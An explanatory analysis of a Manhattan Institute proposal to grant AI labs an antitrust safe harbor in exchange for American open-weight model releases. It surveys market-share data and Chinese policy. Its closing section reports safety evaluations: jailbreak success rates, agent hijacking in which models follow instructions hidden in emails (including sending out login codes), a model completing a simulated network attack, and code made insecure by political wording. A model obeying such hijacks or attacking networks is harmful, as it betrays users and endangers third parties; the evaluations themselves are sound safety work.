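# The Manhattan Institute's Proposal to Trade an Antitrust Safe Harbor for American Open-Weight AI Models

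## What the Manhattan Institute proposed

In the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 policy memo *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a trade between Congress and the American companies that build the most capable AI models. Competing labs would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, for instance against Chinese firms that copy their models. In return, any lab that claimed the protection would have to release capable AI models that anyone can download, on a predictable schedule. Independent testers would check each model for dangerous abilities before its release. The proposal rests on the claim that developers who want a downloadable model now turn first to China because American companies offer them too little to plan around.

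The Manhattan Institute, in New York, calls itself a national free-market think tank in its own history, *Our Story*. Antony Fisher and William J. Casey founded it in 1977, and it became known for its work on welfare, policing and city government. The memo's authors mostly come from similar areas of policy. Gupta is an associate professor at NYU Stern, New York University's business school, where he studies household finance and real estate. Fuller is the institute's executive vice president and has written on housing, land use and transport. The institute's newsletter lists Speer, like the other two, as one of the institute's scholars. A duty to publish one's products is a little at odds with a free-market outlook. The authors concede that the trade is a market intervention, though "a minimally impairing one", and defend it as a way to increase competition in AI as a whole.

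### Open and closed models

An AI language model is a very long calculation. It combines the user's text, converted to numbers, with a fixed set of other numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict the text that should come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software repeatedly makes small adjustments to them until the predictions are good. By the end, the weights contain most of what the developer paid to produce. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, but they still fit in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

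The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret, and people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models open-source, but a strictly open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that others could in principle rebuild the model. James Landay of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes open weights as the answer to the question "Can I run this?" Under the proposed trade, developers would need to release only the weights.

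Open-weight and closed models differ in where a customer's data goes. A user of Claude or GPT sends text to the provider's servers, and the provider can keep the record. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives an example. In January 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it, and OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its own machines. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware keeps both the model and the record. Laptops that Microsoft and Nvidia previewed in May 2026 can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, though a model the size of K3 needs far larger machines.

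Open-weight models are also priced differently. The developer of a closed model sets its price, but once a model's weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to it, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist hosts such as Together AI. Competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, agrees. SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying that open-weight models without dangerous abilities "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, performs within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost.

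After releasing a model's weights, the developer also can no longer revoke anyone's access, update the safety guardrails or prevent misuse, according to Amodei, as reported in Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

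Users with honest purposes sometimes need that freedom. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. When its staff asked leading closed models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Gupta, Fuller and Speer see the episode as a sign of the growing gap between Chinese and American open-weight models.

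### Distillation

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a closed model, because a rival can use the model's answers to train another with similar abilities. In this process, called distillation, the rival sends the stronger model many prompts, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar answers to the same prompts.

Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's models. Senator Adam Schiff's office wrote in a summary of his bill, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that Anthropic had caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, or over 650 per account. Collecting exchanges this way breaks the American companies' terms of service. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's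 Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

Distillation matters to both halves of the trade. The labs want to cooperate against it, and according to the memo, fear of it is part of why they keep even their older models closed. Downloading the weights makes distillation easier because a rival can then query the model without limit, and the lab has no account to ban. The rival can also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which teaches a student model more than the answer alone would.

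### Antitrust law and two kinds of safe harbor

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as quoted by Lawfare, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Competitors may not agree on prices, divide up customers or jointly limit production, and good intentions are a weak defense. Both the government and private parties can sue. Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that an antitrust suit in September 2026 accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

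A safe harbor is a legal provision under which specified conduct does not count as a violation. In the debate over open models, the phrase has two different meanings, and readers could easily take the wrong one from the memo's subtitle, "A Safe Harbor for Open Weights".

Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose an antitrust safe harbor, which covers dealings between competitors. If two labs warned each other about a distillation campaign and someone later sued them for collusion, they could cite the provision in their defense. Schiff's bill, the Collaboration Act for short, would create such a safe harbor without requiring labs to release weights.

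Other writers use "safe harbor" to mean protection from liability for publishing a model. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, holds that open-source generative AI should meet the same legal standards as proprietary AI, and would grant a safe harbor only to genuine non-commercial research. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner leans against making developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build". The trade would not resolve this dispute. Suppose a lab published a model's weights in exchange for the antitrust safe harbor, and a criminal used the model to attack a hospital. The safe harbor would give the lab no defense against a lawsuit from the hospital, because it protects only the lab's cooperation with its competitors.

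### The argument in five premises

The memo followed a summer of alarm in Washington. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth on one independent index, behind only closed American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and some officials considered restricting open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Schiff and three other members of Congress introduced the Collaboration Act on July 23. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

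Gupta, Fuller and Speer's argument comes down to five premises:

1. Chinese labs are the world's default source of open-weight models. Their models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.
2. This is a danger to the United States. The authors hold that Chinese models are easier to turn to malicious ends, write less secure code for some users, repeat Beijing's propaganda and could hide sabotage that no user would be able to find.
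3. American frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, want an antitrust safe harbor so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats.
4. Congress can make that protection conditional. A lab that claims it would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.
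5. Some models are strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property.

The Chinese lead and its dangers are reasons to want more American open-weight models, but they would equally support public funding. The proposal is a trade only because the labs want an antitrust safe harbor, which Congress can grant. It is also voluntary, though the institute obscures this a little in its newsletter by writing that labs "should be obligated" to release models. In the memo, the obligation applies only to labs that claim the safe harbor. A lab that preferred not to work with its competitors and to keep its models closed could carry on as before.

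So Congress's leverage depends on how much the labs want antitrust protection, and they differ on this. Amodei has called for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety work, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters that his company did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

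The Manhattan Institute uses competition to justify including a duty to publish models in a security law. Labs would gain room to act together at the frontier, and in exchange the public would get a wider and more active market below it, where startups and cloud hosts could build on American open-weight models. The paper describes this exchange as a settlement of political economy. The duty to publish resembles an ordinary condition on a government benefit more than a safety measure.

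The memo is less clear about how the releases would win users back. One passage says a chief reason for the popularity of Chinese models is that American releases are one-off events, so developers cannot plan around them. Another says Chinese models win largely on price. A release schedule would let developers plan, but it would help with price only if the American models were also cheap to run, because competition among hosts cannot push prices much below the cost of computing.

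The fifth premise is the most demanding, and the authors themselves call the zone that it describes narrow. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a single scale measured the ability of every AI model. Let $F$ be the ability of the best Chinese open-weight model, $S$ the highest ability at which independent evaluators would still approve a release, and $P$ the highest ability that a lab could give away without exposing its intellectual property. A model of ability $c$ then suits the trade only if

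$$F \le c \le \min(S, P),$$

and no such model exists once $F$ passes either ceiling. Every strong Chinese release raises $F$. $P$ probably rises as well, because a lab has less to lose from giving away an old model once its newest ones have pulled ahead. Whether $S$ keeps pace is harder to say. Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon does not become harmless because a newer model exists.

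Real models' capabilities do not all sit on one scale, though, which makes the proposal somewhat more workable. A developer could try to remove the most dangerous knowledge and keep the coding ability that businesses want. *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, a July 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, urged a similar approach, arguing that America should build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove the dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

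## Are Chinese labs the default source of open-weight models?

The Manhattan Institute's memo calls Chinese labs "the global default for open-weight AI" because developers who want an open-weight model increasingly start with DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen models. A default is what people use when they have no particular reason to use something else. Nobody can observe that directly, but a workable test is whether more than half of the developers who newly choose an open-weight model choose a Chinese one. This test excludes closed models and gives little weight to choices made years ago.

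Under this test, Chinese labs were the default source of open-weight language models by early 2026. But the download shares that the memo cites first are the weakest evidence for this, and one company accounts for much of the lead.

### Downloads

Hugging Face's spring report (2026) calls the memo's 41% for Chinese models a plurality, so most downloads went to models from elsewhere. American models were close behind at 36.5%, and Chinese models had 53% of the two countries' combined downloads. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) cites a count for August 2024 to August 2025 that gave Chinese developers 17.1% and American ones 15.8%, which puts China's share of the combined total at 52%. Both countries' shares are much lower in that count, probably because it included models with no clear nationality, which make up about half of Hugging Face's all-time downloads. The two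 counts should therefore not be read as a jump from 17% to 41%.

Hugging Face also hosts much besides language models, and much of it is tiny. The median model downloaded there in 2025 had 406 million parameters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked only about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and other specialized tools. Cumulative downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, while American models went from 177 million to 723 million and European ones from 65 million to 163 million. By these totals, Chinese models received 62% of the year's new downloads and American models 32%. The Chinese share may be a little high, because Lambert and Brand filtered suspicious spikes out of the data only up to July 2025, and most of the Chinese growth came later. Even so, Chinese models clearly made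 up most of the new downloads of language models, which are the kind of model the memo is about.

Download counts are an imperfect measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so a company's automated tests can download the same small model thousands of times. A bank that downloads a model once and serves it to every employee counts as one download. Downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, aren't included. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find that the other evidence of use follows the same trend.

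The totals also hide how much depends on size. Small models get most of the downloads: those under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters. Among the smallest, Qwen is far ahead. In the middle sizes, which a company might run on a server or two, the most downloaded models were American when Lambert and Brand took a snapshot in May 2026:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Top model from the other country |
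|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (China), 108 million | Gemma 3 1B (US), 36.5 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B (China), 206.8 million | Llama 3.2 1B (US), 68.6 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B (US), 152.4 million | Qwen2.5-7B (China), 133.8 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (US), 68.3 million | Qwen2.5-14B (China), 37.6 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B (US), 21.6 million | Qwen3-Next-80B (China), 15.3 million |
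| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (US), 37.8 million | Qwen3-235B (China), 4.4 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (China), 24.8 million | Llama 3.1 405B (US), 20.6 million |

These are lifetime totals, which favor older models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. But OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in 2025, and the larger one had more than eight times the downloads of its nearest Chinese rival.

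Most downloads of Chinese labs' models are of Alibaba's Qwen, which had 942 million of the 1.15 billion by March 2026, or 82%. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Fortune listed that figure alongside Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but they aren't fairly comparable because Alibaba's figure is its own tally and the others come from a single platform.

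### Derivative models

A derivative is a model made by adapting another, for instance by training it further on legal documents. The memo's figure of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, comes from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. Google came second with 82,506. The 2.6 ratio implies a total of about 58,000 for Meta, so Qwen had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

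The number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen depends on how they are counted. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Many of these have few users, since about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. None of the counts include adaptations that companies keep private. Alibaba has also published more than 460 models, which gives developers more Qwen models to adapt.

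Derivatives are nevertheless a better measure of a "default" than downloads, because someone who adapts a model has chosen to build on it, while an automated test can download a model's files without anyone having chosen it that day. Lambert and Brand counted the new derivatives that appeared each month, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and those that merely repackaged an existing model. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share, which had peaked at 58% because of the French company Mistral, fell to 4%. This is the best evidence for the memo's claim, though Europe's decline also shows that a default in this field can disappear in two years.

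### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, open and closed, and publishes how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model handles. The memo's first two figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

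Those figures are the low and the high. Over the whole year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0%, open-weight models from everywhere else 13.7%, and closed models from outside China 70%. Most of the Chinese growth came in the second half of the year. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share among each month's ten leading open models had reached 72.7% by January 2026.

The memo's third figure, more than 45% of weekly tokens by April 2026, is for "Chinese labs" rather than Chinese open-weight models. Some Chinese labs also sell closed models, so the figure isn't comparable to the earlier 1.2% and 30%, although it reads like part of the same series. The 45% is plausible, since The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* relays a CNBC report that Chinese models had held over 30% every week since February 8 and had at times reached 46%.

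Other figures from the platform need similar care. In February, ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* reported that Chinese models had captured 61% of the global market. That figure was their share of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's ten most popular models, 5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion. The same 5.3 trillion tokens made up 44% of the 12.1 trillion on the platform that week.

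By November the share was higher however it is counted. In the week of November 23 to 29, the Chinese models on OpenRouter's leaderboard handled 166 trillion of 252 trillion tokens and the American ones 14 trillion, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). That is a ratio of almost 12 to 1, but it leaves out 72 trillion tokens that went to models too small to rank. Even if all of those had gone to American models, Chinese models would still have had 66% of the total and nearly twice the American volume. A single DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, handled 100 trillion tokens. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that more than 40 companies offer it through OpenRouter, so it is almost certainly an open-weight model.

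OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however, because they are developers who like to compare models and switch between them, often to save money. A business that buys GPT directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in the data, and neither does a hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists these omissions and warns against equating the figures with global market share. The platform's traffic also grew from 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025, when one Chinese model was in the top nine, to 210 trillion in the corresponding week of 2026. A few heavy users who run automated agents could account for much of that growth.

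Models also rank differently by spending than by tokens. 陈 (2026), writing for a Chinese state outlet in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of OpenRouter customers' spending on programming, the largest category, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. A closed American model therefore earns the most in this category, but the highest-earning open-weight model is Chinese. The memo's claim holds if it is limited to open-weight models and not applied to AI in general.

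### Who builds on Chinese weights

The token figures include commercial use as well as hobbyists and test scripts, though the companies involved are harder to count than tokens. Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saves millions of dollars. DoorDash and the legal AI company Harvey have reportedly sent work from their live products to Chinese models, according to Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves*. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named DoorDash, Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as adopters, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

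Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that about 80% of startups that use open models run Chinese ones, ITC.ua reported. The figure is an investor's impression, and it excludes startups that use only closed models.

Developers outside China also build on Chinese models. The Japanese company Rakuten based its Rakuten AI 3.0 on Chinese weights, and Singapore's national AI program did the same with a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. As the memo points out, so did the developers of some of the largest American open releases of 2026. National counts that go by the publisher's headquarters miss these Chinese origins.

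"Global" is the least supported part of the claim. Hugging Face finds that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, and several governments are funding their own. South Korea named a group of national champions in 2025, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once. Legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma expects dependence on China to grow anyway. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free weights to the telecom equipment that Huawei sold around the world: China gives away the model and sells what surrounds it, such as cloud services.

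### The American releases of 2026

American companies kept publishing weights in 2026. Nvidia released several Nemotron 3 models. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was in OpenRouter's top ten in late November with 4.33 trillion tokens, though that was less than 2% of the week's total and Nvidia was offering it free. Thinking Machines, an American startup, published Inkling on July 14. With 952 billion parameters, it was the largest of the fifteen notable releases in Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026). Two days later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which is about three times as large.

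Raw download totals make the newer American developers look negligible. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Nvidia's models gained 30.7 million downloads, those of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI 14.8 million and IBM's 8.6 million. But new models have had less time to collect downloads, and large ones always collect fewer than small ones. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of its size at the same age:

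$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D(m,t)$ is the number of downloads model $m$ had $t$ days after its release, and $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the tenth-highest download count at that age among models in the same size class $b$. A model that scores 1 has as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model in its class had at the same age. Gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1, but some other Chinese models did as well as the American ones. GLM-5, for example, scored 20 after 30 days.

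This is encouraging for the memo's authors. If developers chose Chinese models out of habit, a new American model would struggle however good it was. Instead they took up gpt-oss and Nemotron quickly. Chinese labs seem to be the default because they usually have the best open-weight model on offer, and they offer one at almost every size. In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the top American open-weight model, on a leaderboard that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. A year later the leader was still Chinese. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro headed the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

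### Will the best Chinese models stay open?

China could lose its lead in open-weight models if its labs stopped publishing their best ones. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see Beijing moving toward a system that could restrict these models without a general ban. Labs would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for use inside China. Reuters has also reported closed-door meetings between officials and Chinese labs about limiting foreign access to frontier models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

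Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to commit to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping asked for security and controllability in the same July 2026 speech in which he called to "encourage open source and openness". Many people took that call as a commitment to open weights, but Webster notes that Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, even where they conflict. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so officials evidently found the security risks of those releases acceptable.

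Webster thinks dissidents with a powerful model are unlikely to turn Beijing against open models, because the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to organize. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so, and that danger grows with each generation of models. But Beijing would also be giving up benefits. Open models bring Chinese startups attention, investors and staff. They also suit labs that are short of chips, because other companies can serve the users while the lab trains its next model. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, add geopolitical influence and the chance to undercut the revenue of American frontier labs.

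The draft export controls that China published on October 16, 2026 fit Webster's reading, and they would also let Beijing do what Fedasiuk predicts. They list 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption therefore protects weights that are already online, but a new model on the list would apparently still need a license, which officials could later make harder to get. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

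Chinese labs may stop releasing model weights even without an order from Beijing. Meinhardt and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the labs can build a lasting business on free models. Baidu and MiniMax switched from closed to open releases in 2025, and a company can switch back. In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba accounts for most downloads of Chinese models, and its approach to its strongest model is already similar to OpenAI's.

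Nobody can recall weights that are already public, but a model family that stops improving loses its users, and Meta's Llama is the precedent. Llama is still the most downloaded Western family, though Meta no longer updates it, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. But its share of tokens among the leading open models on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

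Restricting only frontier models would do less damage to the Chinese lead, because most of that lead doesn't depend on them. Small Qwen models get the downloads, and the four most used models on OpenRouter in late November were all "Flash" versions, a name developers usually give to lighter, cheaper editions. Under the system Cheung and Wang describe, Beijing could hold back the successors to Kimi K3.1 Pro and still leave Chinese labs as most developers' starting point.

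That outcome would make the trade easier to carry out. If the best Chinese open-weight models stopped improving, American labs could match them with older models of their own.

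## What is risky about relying on Chinese models

The Manhattan Institute's memo lists four dangers of using Chinese open-weight models: weak safeguards, insecure code, official propaganda and hidden sabotage. Its evidence comes mostly from tests of models that were current in 2025 or early 2026. Newer tests show that some Chinese labs have greatly improved their safeguards, but DeepSeek has not.

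### Weak safeguards

Safeguards can fail in two ways. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model helps with something it would normally refuse, such as writing malware. In agent hijacking, an outsider targets the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page, which the user's AI agent then reads and obeys.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. An older DeepSeek model, R1, tried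 to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of hijacking tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI has a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But political framing can't explain gaps this large, and FAR.AI, an outside research group, has since found much the same weakness in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* reports that the group got past the model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts.

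Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has done much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each scenario and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents that GLM-5.2 would read. None worked. The model also resisted an automated system that kept refining its attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

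GLM-5.2 complied much more often when requests didn't state a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's software, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

The biology comparison favors the American models because CAISI tested them as the public gets them, with any filters their developers run alongside the model, but tested GLM-5.2's weights alone. This matters for the proposal because an American lab that published its weights could not make anyone else run those filters.

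Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated company network, and it completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results don't show whether K3 refuses less often than those models do.

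### Did China choose weak safeguards?

In the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Gupta, Fuller and Speer rightly conclude that open-weight models are not inherently insecure. But they also suggest that making a model easy to jailbreak is "perhaps a deliberate decision of model design and public policy" by China.

The evidence does not support that conclusion about jailbreaking, because the gpt-oss result is about hijacking, and a model that resists one may not resist the other. The result also shows only what OpenAI achieved with its own staff and budget. A lab that focused on ability and price could end up with weak safeguards unintentionally.

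Chinese models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks, which is also evidence against a national policy of weakness, since such a policy should affect every lab's models. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Zhipu's GLM-4.7, 9.6% against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% against its variant DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates aren't comparable with CAISI's 94%, because the attacks were different. Ticong reported that Huawei, which is on good terms with Beijing, worked with Zhejiang University on a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

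Distillation may cause some of the weakness by accident. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models and compared some that shared the same underlying design. In one comparison, one model scored 56.9 out of 100 for robustness, while another, which had learned only from a stronger model's answers with no correction of its own, scored 2.6. The score measures how well a model handles tampered wording in ordinary language tasks, so it is only limited direct evidence about jailbreaks. But the comparison shows that a lab can badly damage a model's reliability while copying most of a stronger model's abilities.

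Deniz and colleagues found that models with stricter safety training refuse harmless requests more often, the problem that Hugging Face's staff ran into in July 2026. A lab could reasonably prefer a model that refuses less. DeepSeek probably chose weak safeguards for this commercial reason, and other Chinese labs are choosing differently.

The gpt-oss result is more useful as evidence about American labs, because it shows that a frontier lab can publish weights that resist hijacking well for their time. In August 2026, Deniz and colleagues still found that gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 4 handled harmful requests more safely than other open-weight models.

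### Insecure code

The memo's evidence on code comes from two companies that sell security services. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying a line of irrelevant background such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet".

Without such background, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% Lawfare reports for a Western open model in the same study. When the background mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That increase of 8 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline, appears to be the source of the memo's "up to 50%".

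Each background produced 250 programs, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of wording, and chance could produce one or two gaps that large. The overall pattern is better evidence than the headline figure. CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all of which Beijing treats as sensitive. Another AI model graded the code and was 91% accurate on a sample that a person also graded.

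CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that training R1 to follow the party line taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the large US government contractor Booz Allen, covers newer models and a user the memo's readers care more about, the US government. In May 2026, Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said that the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20% and 5%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's score fell by 18%.

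The memo's "three-out-of-four" is accurate but depends on counting a 5% rise from a single experiment. Booz Allen describes the increases as significant for all three models in its press release. A government office that chose its model on this evidence alone would have picked a Chinese one, because Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's (Help Net Security, *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*).

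Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent. The cause may be innocent, because the security of AI-written code depends on wording that should not matter. In *The Language of Security* (2026), removing one phrase from a prompt changed how often Qwen, Phi-4 and another open model wrote insecure code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the effects of small random changes on both American and Chinese models. To show that a model treats American officials worse, a tester would need to compare them with, say, French officials and a Canadian bank. CrowdStrike included many such harmless backgrounds. Booz Allen also tested Chinese and Russian personas, but its headline comparison is only between a US government user and a neutral one.

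The finding about Qwen3-Coder is still serious because 130% is a large change and several widely used programming tools offer the model. Booz Allen says the flawed code often looked correct, so a quick reading would not catch the flaws.

### Official narratives

CAISI's 2025 evaluation included 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but the rates were low. Ticong reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. In English, V3.1 was therefore only about twice as likely as the American models to repeat them.

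The gap between languages was wider in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025 with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. The memo is concerned with English-language products for Americans, but people who use these models in Chinese, inside or outside China, get much more of the propaganda.

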